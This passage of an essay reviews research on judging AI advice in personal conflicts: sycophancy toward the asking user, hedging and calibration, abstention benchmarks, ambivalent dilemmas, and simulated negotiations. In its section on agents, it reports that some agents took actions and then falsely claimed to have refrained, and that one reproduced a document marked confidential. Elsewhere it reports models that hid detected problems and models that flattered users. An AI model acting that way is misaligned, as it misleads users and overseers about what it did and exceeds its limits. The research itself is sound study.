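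The pattern resembles Solomon's paradox, in which people reason less wisely about their own problems than about other people's. But people have something to lose in their own problems. A model has no stake in the conflict, whoever describes it, so the shift comes from who is asking.

A better human comparison is an adviser who criticizes a stranger freely and becomes tactful on learning that the stranger is in the room. Li and colleagues use a theory of this kind, ingratiation theory, which describes how people adjust what they say to win someone's approval. (Why models do something similar is a separate question, and preference training is one suspect.)

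The remedies for people and models also differ. People reason more wisely when they imagine their own problem from a distance. A user could try presenting the quarrel to a model as a friend's, which takes the user out of the conflict without asking the model to imagine anything. The results for the juror and the other posters suggest that the model would be more critical, but whether it would also do more perspective-taking is untested.

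Researchers can tell a model to play someone with a stake in the conflict. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick judged moral dilemmas either as outsiders or after being told to imagine they were the narrator. Playing the narrator shifted their average judgments in the narrator's favour by about 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations. This looks more like Solomon's paradox, but the models were role-playing, and users rarely ask a chatbot to pretend to be them.

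### A test with four narrators

A narrator-switch test would settle how much the user's involvement matters. It keeps the facts of a conflict the same and changes only who tells the story. Take the brothers Dan and Mark and their quarrel over their mother's house. The model would receive four versions:

- A neutral narrator describes the dispute between Dan and Mark.
- A cousin with no interest in the house asks about it.
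- Dan asks about his quarrel with Mark.
- Mark asks about his quarrel with Dan.

Each version would contain the same facts and end with the same question. The cousin's version has a user who isn't on either side, so it can separate the effect of having a user from the effect of that user being involved in the conflict. Versions from both brothers are needed because one may have the better case. If the model favours Dan whoever asks, its answer reflects a judgement about the house, but if it favours whichever brother is asking, the user is influencing the answer.

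Coders would score all the replies by the same rules. They should not know who asked, so the researchers would first have to replace phrases such as "you" and "your brother" with names. Coders should also score each brother's perspective separately, because a single score could hide the effect. Suppose that the replies explained the brothers' views at these invented rates:

| Who tells the story | Replies that explain Dan's view | Replies that explain Mark's view | Average |
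|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral narrator | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cousin | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Dan | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Mark | 30% | 90% | 60% |

When one of the brothers asks, the average falls by only 10 points, but the share of replies that explain the absent brother's view falls by 40. A coder who gave credit for considering anyone's perspective might miss this larger drop entirely, because at least 90% of the replies to Dan explain someone's view.

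Several studies have done part of this. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the two brothers' versions. It uses 60 disputes written for the study, over things like inheritances, loans and overhanging trees. Each has one set of facts and an account from each party's point of view. The paper compares how strongly a model supports the same position when it is "my" opinion and when it is "their" opinion. This shows which side the model takes, but not whether it explains the other side's reasons.

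*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' verdicts about who was to blame changed when the same conflict was told from a different narrative perspective. The changes didn't always favour the narrator. In one story, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea even though caffeine made her anxious. Small changes to the wording or framing reversed the verdict 26 times, and in 24 of those the narrator went from cleared to blamed. Comparing a particular telling with a neutral version would help to show which way it pushes the model.

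*Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared requests for romantic advice written from the original perspective with versions written from a flipped one. The gap in sycophancy between the two versions was modest in the models' first replies and grew in the follow-ups. A narrator-switch test should therefore run for several messages, which the Michigan-style questions about a letter would not do.

It should also include some users whose history is available to the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real chat history from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more when they had information about the user. Stored profiles were associated with the largest increases, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with access to a year of Dan's complaints about Mark may answer him differently from one with no information about him.

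### Do newer models flatter more?

*The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford study by Queen and Zou (2026), repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and estimated how much of each original effect remained. Vladimir Gubailovsky reported the study on the Russian site TechInsider in November 2026, under a headline that translates as "AI models no longer make up references, but flatter more and more".

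The headline is too broad, because six of the eleven findings on sycophancy or deception had largely disappeared in newer models. For example, newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. The finding that grew stronger is that models' praise follows the user's preference. A user's quarrel with a sister is probably closer to the praise finding, because the model has no correct answer to defend. But neither test involved a conflict between people.

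Other evidence on the trend is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models' sycophancy by release date. All of them gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, but the small rise in sycophancy since 2024 was not statistically significant (p = .136). In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface. The same study tested one model through its API twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed, although the model's label had not changed.

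Newer models also differ from each other. In *Sweet Talkers*, both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini became more willing to affirm a user's ethical position as the conversation went on, but Gemini's increase was much smaller. No one has yet measured how the stronger models released since then treat the absent person in a user's quarrel.

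## Intellectual humility in words and in decisions

A coder gives points for intellectual humility when an answer states it, which GPT-4's reply about bedtimes in the 2024 test did not. But we usually also want a humble adviser to check doubtful facts, ask for missing information, change an answer when the evidence goes against it, and sometimes decline to answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who defines the virtue as being aware of one's limitations and being "appropriately modest in expressing one's beliefs", though a coder sees only how the beliefs are expressed.

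No study appears to have checked whether models that earn humility points on social dilemmas also act humbly. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from factual questions, where researchers know the right answer and can tell whether a model's doubt was justified.

### What a hedge can tell the reader

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a hundred answers with a stated confidence of 70%, about 70 should be correct.

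Suppose two models answer the same 100 factual questions and each gets 70 right. Model A ends every answer with "I don't have enough information to be sure." Model B adds that sentence to only 40 answers, 25 of which are wrong. A coder then gives each answer with that sentence 3 points for humility, as Grossmann's rules allow, and gives the rest 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the hedge | 100 | 40 |
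| Wrong answers among these | 30 (30%) | 25 (63%) |
| Wrong answers among the others | No others | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Average humility score out of 3 | 3 | 1.2 |

A reader of Model B's answers knows which 40 to check, and would catch 25 of the 30 mistakes by checking them. Model A's hedges don't help the reader find mistakes, because they appear on right answers as well as wrong ones. Model A still gets full marks, while Model B gets less than half.

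Asking models to state their confidence as a number wouldn't fix this by itself. If Model A wrote "I'm 70% sure" on every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the reader still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A useful hedge also has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Hedging where the answer is known

Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in November 2023, so the results are dated. The models read short stories about social slips, irony and white lies. In one, a man who expects his friend's marriage to fail tells her at the wedding that he's sure she'll be very happy. The models had to explain why he said it. Two raters scored each answer against the test's manual and separately noted whether it contained an uncertainty marker such as "maybe".

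On the Faux Pas Test, GPT-4 scored 92%, close to the 95% of adults in an earlier study, but it hedged in 42% of its answers to German prompts and about 36% of its answers to English ones. On the Story Comprehension Test, it scored at least as well as the adults but hedged in nearly a third of its answers, compared with about 6% for people. The prompts had told it to give the single most likely answer.

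GPT-4's hedges were also a poor guide to its mistakes. With German prompts, it got full marks for a story about irony in all ten runs but hedged in seven of them. For a story about a dare, it earned 55% of the points and hedged in three runs. This compares only two stories, but the pattern looks more like Model A than Model B.

Holl-Etten and colleagues say the markers could reflect real uncertainty or a habit of style learned in training. Answering "maybe" to a question about somebody's motives isn't always a fault, even when the manual lists a correct answer.

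A small model trained on Classical Chinese is a clearer case of hedging in the wrong place. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that the model expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. The likely source is a convention in its training texts, in which a minister calls himself too foolish to know and then gives a detailed, confident answer. The researchers call the result suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. A coder who measured humility by counting expressions of uncertainty would rate the model as humbler on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones.

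### When the evidence contradicts the model

The most detailed study of humble conduct is *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026). It tested how agents respond to knowledge conflicts. Agents are language models that work through a task in steps with tools such as web search. Knowledge conflicts occur when the evidence contradicts the answer the model would give from memory, or when two sources contradict each other.

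The researchers tested five combinations of model and software: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5 in OpenHands (an appendix lists it as GPT-5.2), two sizes of Qwen3.5 in Qwen-Agent, and a small Nemotron model in Nvidia's ToolOrchestra. Some tasks were factual questions that came with two contradictory passages, and each had a control version in which the passages agreed. The other tasks came from three sets of harder research questions: GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. From these sets, they chose questions that the model answered wrongly without tools and for which it kept its answer when asked again, so searching would probably turn up evidence against that answer. The controls for these tasks were different questions, so they may have been easier or harder.

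A judge model, GPT-5, helped to score three behaviours separately from accuracy:

- *Identify* is an F1 score for whether the agent noticed a specific conflict or missing fact while working.
- *Solve* is how often an agent that had noticed a problem followed up with a new search or calculation and then finished properly.
- *Escalate* is how often the final message acknowledged a specific uncertainty, counting only conflict tasks that the agent got wrong.

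Escalate is stricter than Grossmann's scheme. "Sources disagree on the year" counts, but "I don't know" and "please verify" don't.

Accuracy in the four combinations tested with contradictory passages fell from 39–65% when the passages agreed to 3–6.5% when they didn't. Claude had no firm beliefs on these questions to contradict. Across all the tasks, the more accurate agents were less likely to admit doubt when they were wrong. The fitted Escalate rate fell from about 38% at the lowest accuracy to under 10% at the highest, and the Solve rate fell similarly. The Identify rate had no clear relationship with accuracy.

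Part of this may have an innocent explanation, since a good agent may resolve most of the conflicts it notices and make its remaining mistakes where it noticed none. But that can't explain Claude's Escalate score of 0 on BrowseComp. Its Identify score of 90% is only possible if it flagged a problem in at least 82% of the 116 conflict tasks. It got about 52 of those tasks wrong, so at least 30 or so of its wrong answers came after it had flagged a problem. Some of those answers may have included a general warning, which the measure ignores, but none mentioned the particular problem it had flagged.

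The trend itself is less secure because it rests on five combinations, and some of the GAIA results come from only 11 to 13 questions. Three human annotators also found the labels difficult. On a sample chosen to be hard, the judge's agreement with their majority verdict (kappa) was .41 for Identify and .43 for Escalate, well below Grossmann's minimum for coders.

Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions. It told them to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion and to state any doubt that remained. These are the results on MoNaCo for the four combinations with figures for both conditions:

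| Model | Escalate, before | Escalate, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

One paragraph took GPT-5 from almost never admitting doubt to usually admitting it, but its answers got no better. The researchers didn't test whether the falls in accuracy were larger than chance would produce. The effect also depended on the task, since the same paragraph increased how often Claude admitted doubt on BrowseComp only from 0% to 3.9%.

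The new admissions may still have been useful to a reader. To find out, we would need to know how often the agents expressed the same doubts about correct answers, but Escalate covers only wrong ones. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-5 became more like Model B or Model A.

Sun and colleagues conclude that agents should not be judged on accuracy alone. They suspect that training and benchmarks discourage doubt, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. They recommend giving agents an explicit option to abstain or refer the problem to the user, and scoring tests so that a confident wrong answer doesn't earn more than admitting uncertainty.

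### Questions that call for no answer

Declining to answer is a simpler way for a model to act humbly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary fact. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.

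The main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstained. Among 20 models, average recall ranged from .43 to .71. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored .66 with 8 billion parameters and .68 with 405 billion. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered recall from .66 to .46 for one model and from .71 to .43 for another, an average drop of 24 points, though both became slightly more accurate on questions that had answers. Their reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out, much as Claude's answers did on BrowseComp. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect that a problem is unsolvable but do not report this.

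AbstentionBench's judge also counted answers as abstaining if they added caveats or offered several viewpoints, so the benchmark measures stated doubt as much as declining to answer. But it does check that the doubt appears on questions that warrant it.

Those models are now old, but later work supports parts of the result. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models on instructions for robots, again found that more reasoning effort reduced abstention, in the GPT-5.4 family. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a small model trained to abstain could match or beat much larger ones, which suggests that the weakness comes from how developers train models rather than from their size.

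*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question offered four answers and the option to abstain. One version of the questions included the right answer, and in the other the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one. The last column below follows from the paper's accuracy figures.

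| Model | Abstained, right answer offered | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it did answer, right answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% | About 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% | About 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% | About 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0% | 1.5% | About 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues emphasize that removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and they count abstaining as an error whenever the right answer was there. That seems harsh on a model that doesn't know the answer. Astra declined most of the questions but was nearly always right on those it took, so its abstentions probably carried real information, at the cost of some questions it could have answered. It was less good at noticing that every option was wrong, and picked one of them 26% of the time. (The questions passed automated checks, but no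 Arctic scientist reviewed them.)

Abstaining on a quiz has few consequences. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks such as changing a booking, in pairs where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. An agent that expressed doubts but acted anyway got no credit for holding back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

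Agents' reports did not always match their actions. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refrained. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of its runs on tasks that involved changing something. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and then reproduced the contents. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent took no harmful step but never told the user that anything was wrong, though some of these runs may have stalled rather than shown restraint. A coder who saw only the final message would give points for humility to an agent that falsely claimed to have held back, but none to one that held back without saying so.

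### Asking for what is missing

A model that has heard only one side of a quarrel can ask about the other. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who was the president?", which can't be answered without a year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time when they were simply given the question.

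The gap is smaller than it appears, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. Still, nearly all the models answered as if nothing were missing. They asked clarifying questions even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

Newer agents do ask for missing information when they have an easy way to do so. *LHAW* (2026) removed necessary details from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked most often, and its success rate on one set of programming tasks rose by 22 percentage points to 91%. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its runs on a set of office tasks but gained more from each question. Counting an agent's questions would therefore be as crude a measure of humility as counting its hedges.

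In a single reply to a "Dear Abby" letter, a model can write "I'd want to know how your husband sees this", but it won't get an answer, so a coder can't tell whether the answer would have changed its advice.

### Dilemmas without an answer key

All these tests depend on researchers knowing when doubt is justified, which they usually don't with value-laden dilemmas. Researchers can't look up whether Dan should move out of his mother's house, so they can't count how often a model's advice is right or compute its calibration. Sun and colleagues chose knowledge conflicts for this reason. They concede that in open-ended writing a hedge could be humility or sycophancy, and a refusal could be good calibration or too much caution.

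This is a fair defence of the coding scheme. If the advice can't be marked right or wrong, a trained reader's judgement of whether the reply recognizes its limits may be the best evidence available. AbstentionBench labels ambiguous moral dilemmas as questions on which a model should abstain, but abstaining isn't clearly better, since Dan and Mark still have to decide what to do about the house.

The defence applies better to the advice than to the forecasts. Grossmann's interviewers also asked how each story would turn out. Researchers could follow up with the letter-writers a year later and check whether a model's confident predictions came true more often than its hesitant ones.

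Researchers could also test the advice without deciding what the right advice is. After a model has replied to the wife with a disclaimer that it has heard only her side, they could send it the husband's account, for example that he gets up at four for work and can't sleep once she turns on the lamp. If the disclaimer reflected real uncertainty, the model should now reconsider whether he is controlling. If it repeats the same verdict whatever he says, the disclaimer earned points without affecting the advice.

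## Recognizing change and reaching compromise

GPT-4's bedtime reply scored 2 out of 3 on both recognition of change and search for compromise, probably because it sketched two possible futures and suggested a middle way. Keeping track of a change in somebody's views, or reaching a compromise in one's own dispute, is more demanding. Several studies have tested models on such tasks, but none used the wise-reasoning coding scheme, so their evidence is indirect.

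### The CLASH dilemmas

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can judge a high-stakes dilemma as a particular person would. Its 345 dilemmas come from ethics websites on medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a psychiatrist treats transgender teenagers in an area where few doctors can provide hormone therapy. He is thinking of training to provide it himself, but he worries that his patients would then hide their doubts from him for fear that he would delay their treatment.

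GPT-4o drafted a value on each side of every dilemma, in this case fairer access to care and the trust between therapist and patient. For each dilemma, it then wrote 11 descriptions of a "Character A" who weighs the two values in different ways, 3,795 in all. Human inspectors corrected the drafts, and annotators who didn't know the intended answers checked them. Agreement was almost perfect (average kappa .985), which is unsurprising because the descriptions make clear which value, if either, the character puts first. A model only has to say whether Character A would find it acceptable for the psychiatrist to do the training, not whether the psychiatrist should do it, and it can answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

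The descriptions test ambivalence, discomfort and value shifts. Ambivalence is indecision between competing values, as when Character A cares equally about access and trust. Discomfort is unease about a hard choice, even after making it. A value shift is a change over time in what matters to a person.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest from August 2025. Two people also answered the same questions for 50 of the dilemmas. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two people and four of the models. The last three rows are about the character's current view.

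| Character A | Correct answer | People | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 | DeepSeek 3.1 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values both sides equally | Ambiguous | 96 | 51 | 24 | 12 | 63 |
| Is torn but puts one value first | Yes or no | 89 | 95 | 95 | 97 | 85 |
| Feels uneasy about that choice | Yes | 98 | 95 | 99 | 95 | 86 |
| Has switched from one value to the other | Yes or no | 91 | 98 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
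| Has come to value both equally | Ambiguous | 97 | 51 | 60 | 37 | 68 |
| Wavered but kept the old value | Yes or no | 91 | 87 | 77 | 87 | 61 |

The models were good at recognizing discomfort and at following a character who puts one value first, but they did badly on ambivalence. GPT-5 and DeepSeek scored below the 33% that random guessing would give, so they must have been picking a side for characters who hadn't picked one. A chatbot that does the same might tell Dan that deep down he wants to stay in his mother's house, when he is undecided.

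One objection to the answer key is that someone who cares equally about two things can still reach a decision, because the details of a case may favour one of them. For example, if the psychiatrist's patients have no other doctor within a hundred miles, a character who values access and trust equally might well approve of the training, and that definite answer could be thoughtful. But the two people chose "ambiguous" 96% of the time, so the models' judgments of these characters at least differed from people's.

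### Hedged reasoning and a definite verdict

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning was often more tentative than the answer itself. In one dilemma, an employee named Carole will lose her job unless someone debits a customer's account without consent. Qwen3-32B wrote that Character A would have to balance the two values, that "maybe the answer is no", and that maybe A would see the debit as a necessary evil. It then answered "no", although the correct answer was "ambiguous".

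Lee and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek 3.1 often did this, though they don't give a rate. Claude 4 Sonnet's answers matched its reasoning more closely, with uncertain wording leading to "ambiguous" and decisive wording to a clear verdict. The answer format can't explain the mismatch, since "ambiguous" was always an option. The models that Su and Cardie tested on ambiguous factual questions behaved similarly.

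Unsuccessful traces also showed more of what Lee and colleagues call early commitment (favouring one side before weighing both) and overcommitment (sticking to that side afterwards). These labels describe the failures but don't explain why they happen.

The paper also concludes that reasoning models generally do worse on ambivalence than ordinary models from the same family, with Claude as the exception. The evidence is thin. GPT-5 scored 14 points below GPT-4o, but the reasoning version of Qwen scored only about 1 point below the larger ordinary Qwen model.

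A wise-reasoning score can depend on whether the coder reads the model's reasoning trace or only its answer. Qwen's trace considers more than one way Character A might see the debit, and a lenient coder might give it some credit for that. The answer alone gives the user an unqualified "no".

### When a character's values change

Models were much better at stating what a character used to think than what the character thinks now. For characters who started with one value and came to hold both, accuracy was an average of 43 points lower on the current view than on the earlier one, and 66 points lower for GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to detect the change.

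The table suggests another explanation, that most of the models' apparent trouble with changing values is probably trouble with ambivalence. The models did about as well as the two people when a character switched completely from one value to the other, but failed when the change ended in a tie, where the right answer is again "ambiguous". A smaller problem, shown in the last row, is that GPT-5 and Mistral Large were less reliable than people about characters who wavered and then stayed as they were.

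Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, a study of changing beliefs. They gave six older models conversations in which a speaker learns something new. In one, Alex thinks he can book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The models correctly identified the speaker's current belief 64% of the time but the earlier belief only 28% of the time, barely better than chance (25%).

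The two results fit together if change itself isn't the main difficulty. Alex's new belief is definite and comes later in the conversation, so it is easy to find. In CLASH, the old view is the definite one and the new view is mixed. In both cases the models did better on the view that was easier to pick out. (The conversations were artificial, and nobody tested people on them.)

An adviser sometimes needs to consider how a situation looked earlier. To understand why the husband in the bedtime letter was upset last night, it may help to remember that he didn't yet know his wife only wanted to finish a chapter.

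### Changed values and changed circumstances

The wise-reasoning criterion for recognizing change is mostly about changes in circumstances. Cheng and colleagues quote one item from the questionnaire version: "Search for different solutions as the situation changes". In the brothers' quarrel, circumstances change if the roof starts to leak or Dan gets a job in another city, while values change if Dan comes to care less about the house and more about his brother. A coder would probably give credit for predicting either, since both are ways the story could develop, but an answer can get full marks without mentioning anyone's values.

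The tasks also differ. In CLASH, the model is told about a change that has already happened and must work out what follows from it, while the coding scheme gives a speaker credit for expecting that something may change. GPT-4 could earn its score of 2 without tracking anyone's state of mind, so the score is no reason to expect a good result on CLASH, and a poor result there doesn't show that the score was undeserved.

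A chatbot that advises the same user for months needs both skills. If Dan wanted the house in March but wants peace with Mark by June, good advice in June has to start from his wish for peace.

### A simulated dispute over a jersey

On compromise, two studies from the University of Southern California compared models with people in the same role-played dispute. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini and the same Claude and Gemini models. Both used the same 248 human conversations, so the second study doesn't independently confirm how people behave.

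In the story, a buyer has paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey to give to a terminally ill nephew and complains that the wrong jersey came. The seller denies promising a particular player's jersey in the listing. Each has posted an insulting review of the other. They bargain over a refund, the two reviews and an apology from each side until they reach a deal or one of them walks away.

Paid online participants played the human buyers and sellers. In the simulations, one model played both roles, with a separate personality for each. The researchers chose these personalities to match the range among the human participants and described them to the model in 15 adjectives. They also gave each side its own priorities, so one buyer might care most about the refund and another about the apology.

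The researchers measured strategy by having a language model label each statement. A statement counts as a concession if it shows willingness to move from the speaker's initial position, such as "Ok fine, I will give you a refund instead." Threats, accusations and appeals to rules count as competitive. In the 2026 study, the escalation rate is the share of the other side's non-competitive turns that a speaker answers competitively, and the de-escalation rate is the share of the other side's competitive turns that a speaker answers non-competitively.

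The model's labels matched the final human-checked labels 81% of the time on a sample of 25 conversations. But the annotators had disagreed too much when they labelled statements from scratch, so they instead judged whether the model's labels were correct. This is an easier task, and it may have made them more inclined to accept its labels.

The 2025 study reports how the conversations ended:

| | Average rounds | Ended in a walkout | Average gap between the two sides' scores |
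|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |

GPT-4.1 came closest to people in how much anger it showed, how that anger rose and fell, and how far the two sides adapted their wording to each other. A classifier still rated its anger about 64% higher than people's on average. Claude's anger was more than twice as high as people's, yet Claude never walked away. Claude's mix of strategies was also the most similar to people's, while GPT-4.1's was much less similar.

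However, similarity to people isn't a measure of wisdom. The people in these conversations walked out about one time in eight, and a model that imitated them perfectly would do the same.

### Conceding early

In the 2026 study, people relied most on facts. They tended to start by establishing what had happened and moved on to needs, proposals and concessions later. The models mostly started with proposals, and conceded earlier and more often than people. Of the models, only Claude spent much time on the facts at the start.

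The models also reciprocated cooperation more consistently than people did. GPT-4o mini escalated readily, Claude strongly favoured de-escalation, and people's behaviour was more mixed. In all three models, agents with more agreeable personalities scored lower, but there was no such link in the human data.

The prompt told the models to offer "at least one compromise or concession" whenever they rejected an offer, so some of the extra concessions may come from following instructions rather than from giving in too easily. The researchers could find out how many by running the simulations again without that line.

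### Advising a compromise and making one

An adviser who recommends a compromise to other people gives up nothing. GPT-4 could suggest "a bedtime that suits both" without naming a time, and a coder can give that answer full marks for search for compromise. The wife still has to name a time, give up part of her evening, and decide whether to offer another half-hour, ask for something in return or hold firm if her husband refuses.

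*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) shows that understanding the other side isn't enough to negotiate well. Agents haggled over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and some received a list of what mattered most to the other side. These agents identified those priorities early and accurately in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably use them to trade something they cared little about for something they wanted.

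When only the seller had the list, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one. The final deals were no more efficient when the agents had to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. The study used two older models and no human negotiators, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

People and models can also reach a similar compromise in different ways. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a game adapted from an experiment with 764 people, in which two players look for food together. Each picks one of nine locations, and those with more food carry a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair then goes to the midpoint of the two choices. Among both people and agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, cautious players took more risks with a partner than alone, and bold players took fewer.

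But people adjusted to their partner's latest move, while the agents showed no detectable response to it. The cautious agent also conceded more than the bold one, whereas among people the bold player conceded more. In a real quarrel, a person who keeps moving towards the middle whatever the other side does can concede far too much.

Older results, including those on the jersey, may make current models look worse at bargaining than they are. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models achieved more of the combined gain available to the two sides.

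### The limits of role-play

The people in the jersey conversations were playing roles, so none of them had really lost $75 or risked disappointing a dying nephew. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 study that people may behave differently in real disputes. Someone with money and a reputation at stake might concede less or walk out sooner.

The models' priorities come entirely from the prompt, and Kwon and colleagues noticed that models sometimes bargained in ways that didn't fit those priorities. Gemini was playing an angry customer or seller with a particular personality when it walked out of more than half of its conversations. It might behave quite differently as an assistant asked to settle the same dispute.

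Asking a model to answer as a participant can change its performance. On CLASH, accuracy fell when the questions put the model in the first person instead of asking about Character A. A chatbot usually gives advice, but the simulations make it a party to the conflict. They show that a model can recommend compromise and still bargain badly, but they don't show that its advice to the couple was bad.

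### When compromise is the wrong advice

In one simulated conversation from the 2026 study, a buyer and a seller, both played by Claude, settle a dispute without a refund for the buyer. The buyer says that the listing mentioned Kobe Bryant and that the seller changed it later. The seller denies this and asks for screenshots. The buyer insists but offers to "meet halfway". In the end, both sides remove their reviews and the seller apologizes.

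Nobody established what the listing had said, so the buyer may have given up money the seller owed them, or the seller may have apologized for something that never happened. The deal doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between their accounts. Two tired people might still prefer it to another week of arguing, and that can be a good reason to settle.

Suppose two brothers disagree about their mother's will. Mark says it left the house to both of them equally, and Dan says it left the house to him alone. Halfway between these claims, Dan would own three-quarters of the house, which is wrong whichever brother is right. The sensible advice is to read the will. Rewarding the midpoint also encourages people to exaggerate. If the will split the house equally, Dan would gain an extra quarter by claiming all of it. If the will is lost, a negotiated split may be better than years in court, but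 it wouldn't establish what the will said.

In cases of abuse, one side's demand may deserve no weight at all. For example, a woman might write that her husband reads her messages every night, threatens her if she objects, and has offered to read them only at weekends. A reply that recommends accepting this offer, or suggests once a month instead, treats his control over her as an interest to balance against her privacy. She may also agree to terms because she is afraid of him. A better reply would tell her that she doesn't owe him access to her phone, and would help her find support and stay safe.

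Such a reply might get no credit for search for compromise. It could get credit if it warned her against compromising, because Grossmann's manual gives full marks even for predicting that a couple *won't* compromise. But then a warning against a bad deal would get the same score as a recommendation to accept it. In either case, a researcher couldn't tell from the score whether the advice was good.

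The questionnaire has the same gap. Respondents get credit for having "considered first whether a compromise was possible" (*Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China*) and for trying "to find a way to accommodate both of us" (*The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon’s Paradox*). Considering a compromise is nearly always harmless, but accommodating both sides is a good idea only if both have a reasonable claim.

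Wisdom researchers could reply that by compromise they never meant settling halfway between two claims. Grossmann (2023) lists compromise together with the integration of different perspectives, which requires understanding the claims before combining them. *Wisdom*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes perspectival metacognition as a way to reach sound judgments in "complex and ambiguous situations", and a dispute that one document can settle is not such a situation. Grossmann and colleagues also conceded that wisdom may sometimes mean accepting a conflict.

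This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it leaves the coder with a problem. Grossmann chose his letters for people to discuss, whereas users send chatbots all kinds of quarrels, including some that only look ordinary. The bedtime letter could describe a husband who is fussy about bedtime or one who controls much more of his wife's life. A compromise on bedtime would suit the first marriage but might hide the problem in the second.

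Models can also propose a compromise where the facts don't support one. In a CLASH dilemma about whether a town should allow a Sikh temple, Character A cares about avoiding prejudice but consistently puts peace and safety first. Llama 3.1 8B correctly noted this priority, then called allowing the temple "a compromise between these conflicting values" and answered "ambiguous". About 85% of the wrong answers that Lee and colleagues examined involved some confusion about the character's values, though this problem was worse in small models like this one.

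A better test would include letters where compromise is the wrong advice. Researchers could give a model two versions of the bedtime letter, the original and one with an added sentence saying that the husband hides his wife's car keys whenever she stays up late. If the model recommends a compromise in 90% of its replies to the original and 10% to the altered version, it is responding to what the husband does. If the second figure is 85%, the model's high score on the original is weak evidence of good judgement.

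## Whether high scores show reasoning or a learned style

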